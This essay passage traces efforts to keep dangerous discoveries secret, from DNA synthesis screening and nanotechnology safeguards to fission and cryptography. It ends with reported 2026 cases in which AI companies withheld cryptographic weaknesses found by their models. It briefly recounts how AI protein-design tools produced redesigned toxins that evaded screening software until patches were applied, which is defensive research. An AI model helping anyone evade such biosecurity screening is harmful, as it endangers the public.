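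On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that carries penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal funding for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, using software that a government standards agency has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Similar rules apply to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. With limited exceptions, a machine must not run any job that verified software has not approved.

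According to Harvard Medical School, scientists with NIH funding must use certified suppliers for DNA from 13 July 2027 and for the machines from 11 October 2027. Private buyers can still use suppliers that don't screen orders. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and several large suppliers also support it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

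Unlike withholding, screening can reduce the danger from information that is already public. Nobody can withdraw the 1918 sequence, but a supplier can still refuse to make it for a stranger, so the sequence is less like the finished bomb design that Kurzweil and Joy described. Their worry still applies to an attacker who finds a careless supplier or has the skill and equipment to make the sequence without one.

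### Tiered access for AI-designed proteins

Screening software works by recognising sequences, so a disguised sequence may get past it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this with freely available AI tools in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. A protein is a chain of chemical units whose order determines its shape and much of what it does. The AI tools can propose a different chain that may fold into the same shape and do the same thing. The team redesigned proteins of concern this way, on computers only, and found that screening software could not reliably detect the new versions.

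The researchers treated the flaw they had found in screening tools much as a computer security team treats a flaw in software. They worked with the companies that make the tools, and the companies installed repairs before the paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The repairs greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work, but the tools still missed some. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion paper, describes how researchers, companies and other organisations coordinated the work.

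Publishing all the data would have given readers a collection of disguised toxins, but without any of it, other scientists could not have checked the result or improved the repairs. *Science* published the general finding, and the hazardous data went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that sorts it by how dangerous it is and checks who is asking for it and why.

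This arrangement has an organisation willing to run it, which the H5N1 board lacked in 2012. It also comes closer than any earlier case to what Kurzweil and Joy requested in 2005. The main difference is that a private body is in charge. IBBIS decides case by case, with the journal's cooperation, and no treaty or criminal law obliges other researchers to use it. That makes it more like the science guilds Joy described to Gertner in 2004. It may also share their weakness, since a team that sees no danger in its data does not have to hand them over.

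The arrangement has not been tested much so far. Anyone competent could use the same public tools to produce similar proteins, so the restricted data would mainly save an attacker time. The repairs provide most of the public's protection, and they were possible because the defenders were a few companies that could update their software quickly. The repairs also depend on a protein resembling one already known to be dangerous. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting harmful proteins nobody has made yet would be a significant challenge.

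### Withholding data from AI models

Some developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. A genome model learns patterns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text, and it can predict the effects of mutations or propose new sequences. The developers of Evo 2, a large genome model with open weights, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. They wanted it to be poor at designing such viruses but still useful for other biology. Such exclusions may not last once the weights are public, because other people can train the model further on their own data.

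In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed controlling some of the data as well. Their paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), starts from a call, endorsed by more than 100 researchers, to prevent misuse of these models. They want to keep most biological data open and control only the small part that would most help someone misuse a model, such as measurements that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

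Withholding these measurements is more promising than withholding a genome. A sequence already in a public database has been copied many times, and anyone with a sample can sequence a new genome cheaply. Finding out what hundreds of mutations do to a virus takes a specialised laboratory and much work, so few groups could produce the same data independently. Public funders pay for much of this research and could set conditions on the results before the experiments begin. The H5N1 board could not do this because it saw the papers only after the work was complete.

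Restrictions would do the most harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the proposal would have worked in early 2020, when vaccine designers started work within days of seeing the virus's genome. Laboratories around the world then studied how its mutations affected transmission and immunity, the subjects the proposal singles out. If vetting a newcomer had taken even a few weeks, some of those laboratories would have been held up. The botulinum case is a reason to take this concern seriously, because the delay there affected the CDC, which nobody would have considered a security risk.

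AI companies have begun to vet the users of their biology tools. NTI reports that OpenAI has a trusted-access programme for its model GPT-Rosalind, and that Anthropic has one for Claude Science. Both companies can refuse a customer or withdraw access later, whereas the editors of *Science* and *Nature* could not restrict access to a paper once they had printed it.

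## What became of the nanotechnology Joy feared?

The nanotechnology Joy feared did not exist in 2000 and still does not, whereas the biologists were arguing about viruses and toxins that already existed. According to Ball in *Techno-pipe dreams*, nanotechnology was still Joy's main worry, and "gray goo" had the place in public fears that superintelligent AI has today.

### Assemblers and gray goo

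Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules and rely on random collisions to make them react. An assembler, the molecular machine Drexler imagined, would instead position reactive molecules so that they bonded where a designer wanted. It could also build another assembler, and in his 1986 design each one carried a complete set of plans for itself.

The danger came from replicators copying themselves. Suppose a replicator weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and takes an hour to copy itself. The number would double every hour, so after 100 hours there would be 2^100 replicators, weighing more than a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth. Real replicators would run short of food and energy long before that, as bacteria do. Drexler's warning therefore depended on replicators being hardier than any living thing and able to feed on a wider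 range of materials. He also imagined artificial plants that would crowd out real ones and have leaves no animal could eat.

Joy had known about this for years without worrying much. He used to describe nanotechnology to people and then assign them homework: use it to create a vampire and, for extra credit, an antidote. Around 1989 physicists convinced him that it might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. Hasslacher's news about molecular electronics changed his mind in 1999. He went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how much of the section on dangers he had forgotten.

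The news of molecular electronics was weak evidence about assemblers, because a molecule that switches a current doesn't build anything. Joy connected the two because he expected profits from molecular electronics to draw investment into every kind of nanotechnology. Molecular electronics is well behind his schedule. In August 2026, MIT engineers announced a way to put molecules into electronic devices without damaging them (Zewe, 2026, *Turning molecules into reliable electronic devices*).

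### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies. In February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay, he, Merkle and others met for a weekend in Monterey, California, and drafted safety guidelines. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) reports that they were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when the essay appeared. They invited Joy to a session that May, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, an idea he repeated to Gertner four years later.

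The main rule in the June 2000 version was the one Kurzweil endorsed, against replicators that can copy themselves in a natural environment. The drafters suggested several ways for engineers to comply with it:

- A machine could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, so that any machine that escaped would starve.
- It could have a termination date.
- It could store its plans in encrypted form, so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. Evolution needs copies that differ slightly and still work, and this would leave it none.
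- It could depend on instructions broadcast from outside.

The last of these is Merkle's broadcast architecture, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in detail in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A central computer sends the same simple instructions to many building machines, called constructors, which carry them out without storing them. The signal could be as simple as a pattern of pressure changes in the surrounding fluid. A constructor that drifts away stops working because it no longer receives instructions. Each constructor can also be smaller and simpler, and the operator can switch all of them to a new product by changing the broadcast.

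These designs guard against accidents but do much less against malice, because a capable engineer who wanted a weapon could leave the safeguards out. Jacobstein conceded that terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that survive in the open. The guidelines therefore also restrict access. Developers were to protect their designs from unplanned distribution and give the means of molecular manufacturing only to responsible people who had accepted the guidelines, while anyone could have safe finished products. This was tiered access to a method, drafted five years before Kurzweil and Joy proposed it for the 1918 genome.

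The drafters did not want a ban, arguing that even if one were 99.99 percent effective, the remaining 0.01 percent would develop the technology. Max More made the same objection without the number. The argument assumes that so small a remainder could do the work alone. The drafters did not endorse a treaty either, and hoped that researchers would accept the rules voluntarily, as biologists had accepted those on gene-splicing. By 2006 the guidelines were in their sixth draft and had become scorecards on which companies and governments could rate themselves from zero to five. Jacobstein admitted that open talk of long-term risks and regulation had made the guidelines hard for industry to accept.

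### Could an assembler work?

Many chemists thought the machine addressed by the guidelines was impossible. The best known was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He wrote in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, that such robots would never arrive.

Smalley argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control a reaction, because it would have to control every atom near the reaction site. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because the atom they were holding would bond to them. An interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* had raised both problems in 1997, so Joy could have addressed them in his essay, but Hasslacher's news about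 electronics resolved neither.

Freitas and Merkle replied that these objections apply to building with positioned molecules, not to self-replication. They are right, since bacteria replicate without mechanical fingers. But if Smalley was right about the chemistry, the hard, mechanical replicators of the gray goo scenario could not exist.

Drexler answered Smalley in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange that December, with an introduction by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, which do much of the building in living cells, position other molecules precisely without them.

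Smalley accepted Drexler's example of enzymes and ribosomes, but replied that they work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make silicon crystals, steel, or most of what modern technology needs. He argued that Drexler's machine would therefore either have the limits of living things or depend on a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

Drexler chose the second option. His factories would contain computers, conveyors and devices that press molecular parts together, with no enzymes or roaming swarms. Holding the parts in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules involved apart. He expected a suitable device to perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer chip. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work this way must be "very, very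 short".

Both men also had research funding in mind. Smalley was a leading advocate of the US government's nanotechnology programme and thought that frightening talk threatened public support for it. Baum names Joy's essay as one of two notable sources of such talk. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children". Drexler thought that false assurances that molecular factories were impossible would cause a worse backlash later. He wanted a national effort to build them, and wrote that failing to do so would amount to unilateral disarmament.

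Smalley's side won the argument over funding. The nanotechnology bill Congress passed that year included a study of "molecular self-assembly" in place of a planned study of molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes an industry spokesman as saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "sci-fi notions". In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence that such machines were possible. They focused on a more immediate problem, the possible toxicity of very small particles.

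Drexler had by then moved away from the machine that alarmed Joy. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need general-purpose replicators. Specialised tools, each fixed in place and supplied with parts and power, could make small components, and larger tools could join these into bigger ones. The whole factory could still make another factory, but Jacobstein wrote that a single machine taken out of it would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket. If this is right, nobody has a commercial reason to build a free-living replicator, and the laboratory accident that Joy feared becomes much less likely. Someone could still build a replicator as a weapon, or use the factory to make ordinary weapons cheaply and in huge numbers.

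### Where assemblers stand in 2026

Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible would probably come by about 2020. Drexler had predicted in 1986 that assemblers would exist within 30 years, according to *Drexler's nanotech forecast*. Neither forecast came true, and Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) describes the goal as still far from reality.

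Drexler's kind of chemistry now works on a very small scale. In May 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, whose researchers include Merkle and Freitas, described placing carbon atoms on silicon two at a time (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). The team used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. They reversed the arrangement by standing molecules upright on a surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them.

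Each molecule carried two carbon atoms with a protective cap of iodine. The team knocked hydrogen atoms off the chip to create a reactive spot, removed the iodine, and brought the spot down onto the carbon until a bond formed. When they pulled the chip away, the two carbon atoms broke off the molecule and stayed on the chip. They then repeated the process with a fresh molecule. They could also add a second pair of carbon atoms to a pair already in place.

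The intended reaction happened in 84 to 97 percent of attempts, depending on the step. This counts against Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together mostly gives the wrong result. The experiments have not yet refuted his claim about the short list, because they used only one molecular tool to attach one kind of fragment.

The work is also far from producing an assembler. The largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms and was made at four degrees above absolute zero. The team lowered the chip 50 trillionths of a metre at a time and took an image after each move, whereas Drexler had hoped for a million reactions a second. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, the chance of completing a hundred steps without an error is about one in 1,400. The chip cannot copy itself or the microscope around it.

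Most molecular engineering has taken another course. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, once captivated by Drexler's book, wrote in a July 2026 update to his online notebook *Nanotechnology* that even people inspired by Drexler had ended up doing wetter, messier work, "in a word, chemical". He still thought that without the book, useful nanotechnology would have come later or not at all.

### The price of a broad ban

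Nobody discovered how to make a dangerous replicator, so there was no recipe for anyone to withhold, leak or rediscover. Nanotechnology therefore provides no evidence about whether secrecy works, and supports neither Joy nor Pacotti on that question. The Foresight rule against free-living replicators has held for a quarter of a century because nobody has been able to break it, so it does little to show that Kurzweil's narrow limits work.

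Assemblers still don't exist, which supports Dertouzos's doubts about judging technologies in advance. Joy was a gifted engineer who had read the main book twice and consulted physicists, and he still misjudged how close the danger was. His mistake about timing doesn't prove that assemblers are impossible, and some of the delay may be due to the lack of money after 2003. The delay also lends a little support to Brown and Duguid, since technical difficulty and professional scorn held the technology back without a ban.

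A ban on the whole field would have stopped a lot of useful research. In 2003 Drexler listed organic synthesis, protein engineering and computational chemistry among the research he thought was leading towards molecular factories. Blocking the path to assemblers in 2000 would have meant restricting much of modern chemistry and part of medicine. A law against anything called "nanotechnology" would have stopped what Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* calls the evolutionary kind, which has little to do with self-copying machines and was about to put more products on the market. Jacobstein's examples include drugs, computer memory, sensors and water purification.

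Later work would also have suffered. In DNA origami, researchers fold strands of DNA into designed shapes that may carry drugs or detect disease. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, reports steady advances, though the structures are still hard to keep stable and to make in quantity. Joy, who later praised carbon nanotubes, might answer that he never meant to stop such work, but he didn't specify which experiments he wanted stopped.

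Joy expected molecular electronics to supply the computing power for intelligent machines, his third field, but capable AI arrived on conventional silicon chips. Kurzweil also got the order wrong. According to Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, he predicted in 2005 that full molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2025 and superhuman AI a few years later. Researchers are now using AI to advance nanotechnology. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that moves individual molecules into place.

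## Can governments keep a discovery secret?

Nuclear physicists and cryptographers, unlike the nanotechnologists, had discoveries to hide, and governments helped hide them with money, guards and criminal law. Cryptography is the better guide to AI research because a new way to make or break a code is pure mathematics, while a bomb needs uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge.

### Szilard's campaign

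Physicists were the first to try to keep fission secret, and they acted without any government. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could make an atom release energy and more than one new neutron, those neutrons could do the same to other atoms. He did not know which element would work, but he patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In January 1939 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, published evidence that neutrons split uranium.

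Whether a chain reaction could grow depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The *g*th generation contains *k*^*g* fissions, so the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With *k* = 2, the eightieth generation would split about half a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb eighty generations take less than a millionth of a second. For *k* to exceed 1, each fission has to release more than one neutron, and several laboratories were about to measure how many it released.

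On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group he expected to look for these neutrons, and raised the possibility of not publishing the results. In March, Szilard and a colleague detected the neutrons at Columbia University in New York, as did Enrico Fermi's group in the same building. Fermi thought a bomb was a remote possibility and disliked secrecy, but both groups asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

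Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. His group had already reported the neutrons in *Nature*, and when Szilard's allies cabled him, he answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had covered similar work. On 22 April *Nature* printed the Paris group's estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). By then the Columbia physicists had given up on secrecy and released their own papers. On 24 April Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, and his assistant wrote to the German War Office that uranium might make an explosive far more powerful than any other.

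This fits Max More's prediction, since one refusal was enough to end the agreement. But Joliot-Curie was a leading scientist in a friendly country, not a rogue. He believed in open science, had a claim to priority and doubted that everyone else would stay silent. He also had no reason to think the Americans would protect his credit if he waited.

### The silence that worked, and what it gave away

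Szilard had more success in 1940, when he got Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used to slow them down in a reactor. But in June, *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium, and British physicists protested. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American editors to send papers on fission to a committee of the National Research Council, which advised authors whether to wait. The first paper on plutonium by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues reached *Physical Review* in January 1941 but wasn't published until 1946.

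No law required physicists to follow Breit's system. It succeeded where Szilard's letters had failed partly because Europe was at war, and even the Paris group had stopped publishing and left a result in a sealed envelope with the French Academy of Sciences. The system also let physicists keep credit for their discoveries, since the journal recorded the date each paper arrived.

Fermi's measurement of graphite may have been the most valuable result the physicists withheld. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples were impure. The German project chose heavy water instead, which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth having. Some German scientists suspected the impurities anyway,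 and the army thought pure graphite too expensive, so historians disagree about how much withholding the figure mattered.

Withholding papers on fission kept their contents secret, but it also revealed that secret work was under way. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and in 1940 he published a short note about it in *Physical Review*. Early in 1942, as a young air force officer stationed near a university library, he looked for replies and found none. He noticed that American papers on fission had stopped and that the leading physicists were no longer publishing. He concluded that the United States was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April.

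Flerov's letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had obtained British plans for a bomb the year before. Spies did more to undermine secrecy than inference did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, handed over the design of the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Even with first-rate physicists and a stolen design, the Soviets still needed four years, largely because they had to find uranium and build reactors.

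In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began an experiment to test how much protection the secrecy of the design gave by itself. It had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public sources, and by 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged workable. Because capable people could work out the design in about three years, controlling nuclear weapons depended for decades afterwards more on guarding plutonium and enriched uranium than on guarding ideas.

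### Stopping a magazine

The United States also has a law, the Atomic Energy Act, that makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never saw a government document. The government tested this law in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the principle together from encyclopedias, interviews and visits to weapons plants that were open to reporters.

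In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade the magazine to publish the article. Such an order is a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow because it silences a speaker before any harm has happened. Warren accepted that the article would not enable someone to build a bomb in a basement, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would limit free speech for a time, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

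The order lasted about six months. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur weapons historian, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article appeared in the November issue. No higher court ruled on the law, so nobody knows whether one would uphold it.

Warren's argument from unequal mistakes is similar to the case for delaying publication whenever one is unsure. The argument holds if the order keeps the information from people who might misuse it. But five countries already had hydrogen bombs, and the facts were scattered through public libraries. By suing, the government also told readers that Morland had got something right. An injunction is better suited to a secret that one publisher holds and nobody else can piece together.

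### Twice-invented codes

British government mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but academics rediscovered it within a few years. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one number for locking messages and keeps another secret for unlocking them, so strangers can write to each other safely. The method now protects most internet traffic.

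The best-known version starts with two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, whose product is *n*. The receiver publishes *n* and an exponent *e*. The sender raises the message *m* to the power *e*, divides by *n* and sends the remainder. The receiver raises that remainder to a secret power *d* and divides by *n* again, which leaves *m* as the remainder. If *p* is 3 and *q* is 11, then *n* is 33, and choosing 3 for *e* gives 7 for *d*. To send the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves 4. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can calculate *d*, but an eavesdropper sees only *n* and has to factor it, and in practice *n* has more than 600 digits.

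James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that such a system was possible but did not know how to build one. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem in 1973 and found a special case of the method above in a single evening. His colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. The Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the factoring method the following spring, and it became known as RSA after their initials.

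| Discovery | In secret | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Encryption that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key in the open | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

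Nobody leaked the discovery, and GCHQ acknowledged only in December 1997 that it had made the discovery first. Secrecy still kept the methods from others for no more than seven years, even though very few people outside government worked on cryptography at the time. One of them was Ralph Merkle, who later designed the broadcast architecture for nanomachines. As a student in 1974, he found a cruder way to agree on a key. GCHQ gained little from its lead, because computers were too slow and it did not see how to put the methods to use. Ellis needed years of thought to pose the question and Cocks answered it in a single evening, which shows how much of the difficulty lay in knowing what to look for.

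A second secret from the same period lasted much longer and did some good. In 1974, IBM engineers designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. A codebreaker using it encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the results differ. The engineers strengthened the cipher against the attack and kept the attack secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, already knew of it and had asked them to keep quiet because it would work against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered and published the attack in 1990, and found that the American standard resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994.

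The attack stayed secret for about sixteen years, and the defenders had their protection in place throughout. This is the clearest exception to Pacotti's claim that secrets soon get out and hamper defenders more than attackers. But IBM could protect only its own cipher. Designers elsewhere did not know about the attack and kept making ciphers that were vulnerable to it, which the NSA remained free to exploit. The unexplained changes also led outsiders to suspect for years that the NSA had weakened the standard.

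### Asking authors to wait

After academics took up cryptography, the NSA tried to slow them down. In 1977 one of its employees wrote to the engineering society that had printed Diffie and Hellman's paper, warning that publishing such work might violate arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. Its director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities, and in 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended a trial in which researchers would voluntarily send the NSA their manuscripts before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse.

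Many researchers cooperated, and the agency objected to few papers. But a voluntary system depends on everyone who handles a manuscript, including the referees, and in 1989 this one failed to keep a paper secret. Merkle had designed some new ciphers at Xerox, and the NSA asked that his paper on them stay unpublished. Xerox, which did business with the government, agreed. But somebody who had received a copy passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it online.

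Compulsory secrecy did not work much better. In January 1987 the US Patent Office placed a secrecy order on a method Shamir and two colleagues had invented for proving one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. The inventors were Israelis working in Israel, and they had already lectured on the method in several countries. The government withdrew the order within days.

During the 1990s the dispute moved to the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour by two votes to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, but the government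 relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the court could decide. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

Neither decision protects code as fully as a newspaper. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld the order against the hacker magazine that had linked to DeCSS. It agreed that code is speech, but said that Congress may regulate what code does when someone runs it. An AI researcher who writes a paper about a training method therefore has strong protection in the United States. Model weights have weaker protection, because nobody writes them to be read and their main use is to run the model.

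### The undisclosed discoveries of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that it was keeping mathematical discoveries secret. The NSA said that several "frontier SI companies" (SI stands for superintelligence) had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. It urged the owners of classified systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies endorsed the advice. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

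Anthropic (2026) confirmed part of the story on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would publish neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

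All of that is official, but the following details come from journalists' unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies and the administration had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. By this account, the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google nearly halted its cryptography research in November. The NSA has also proposed requiring people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography, and that it should see any significant finding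 first.

VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused, but Reuters' sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not confirm a pause, but he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

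Nobody outside a small group knows which methods are weak, or how weak. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) collected the guesses. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company whose staff had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the weaknesses affect both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key method, which relies on a different mathematical problem and uses shorter keys. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that a widely used 256-bit curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even when an attack is still impractical. Soghoian adds that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses.

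Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptographic library, arrived at one of these guesses by Flerov's method. He looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves can be attacked without a quantum computer. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance does not describe any algorithm as broken and accepts RSA with longer keys as a stopgap. If Valsorda is right, the government revealed the attack's target by telling people how to protect themselves. Foreign intelligence services can read the same guidance and have many more mathematicians to interpret it.

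The government could hardly have avoided this, because thousands of organisations must act to replace cryptography throughout the economy, and they will not do it urgently without being told why. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but have brought that forward to the first half of 2027. A June 2026 order gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, though the government now wants to go faster. Some devices will need new hardware because nobody can update the code that checks their software. Secrecy also cannot fully protect messages already sent, because adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, as the NSA warned.

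### The lattice papers

Anthropic handled another such discovery differently. On 30 November it published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points behind most post-quantum cryptography. The papers included a new theoretical attack found by an unreleased model. Anthropic had first shown the results to the government and a panel of outside cryptographers. The company said the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems but lower long-term confidence in one family of lattices. The outside cryptographers agreed that the attack does not threaten any cryptography in use. Within days, everyone who relied on the new standards could read the attack, check the proofs and see an independent opinion.

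No such check is possible for the undisclosed findings, and the public had only rumours. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply and that shares in security companies rose. A US official felt obliged to say that people did not need to hoard food. Soghoian fears that panic will lead organisations to replace their systems too hastily and cause some of those systems to fail. The agencies could have avoided some of this confusion by letting independent cryptographers see the findings and vouch for their seriousness without revealing the method.

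The difference in treatment still makes sense. The lattice attack was theoretical and concerned systems that the world is only now adopting, so publishing it helps people choose better ones. The other discoveries affect cryptography already in wide use, and defenders know how to respond without seeing the mathematics. In the terms of the H5N1 dispute, the warning can be cleanly separated from the recipe.

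The reported pause is harder to defend than the secrecy. Withholding a result keeps it from attackers, but a pause also stops researchers from finding results they would have reported. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

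There is an argument for a narrow pause, though. Further attacks on RSA or elliptic curves would add little for defenders, who already have to replace both, and would give spies more to steal. That argument does not cover research on the post-quantum standards, where the lattice papers were useful because the replacement is still under way. Reuters' sources describe a near standstill in cryptography at leading American companies. If they are right, that is closer to the broad limits that Kurzweil opposed. One of the sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it, much as Shamir nearly did in 1987.

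### Two laboratories, one theorem

Whether the secret lasts depends mainly on how soon someone else finds it, and events in mathematics in autumn 2026 suggest that could be very soon. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, recorded in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal model had found the central algorithm without human input on 16 October. That was ten days before OpenAI published, so OpenAI's paper cannot have prompted the discovery.

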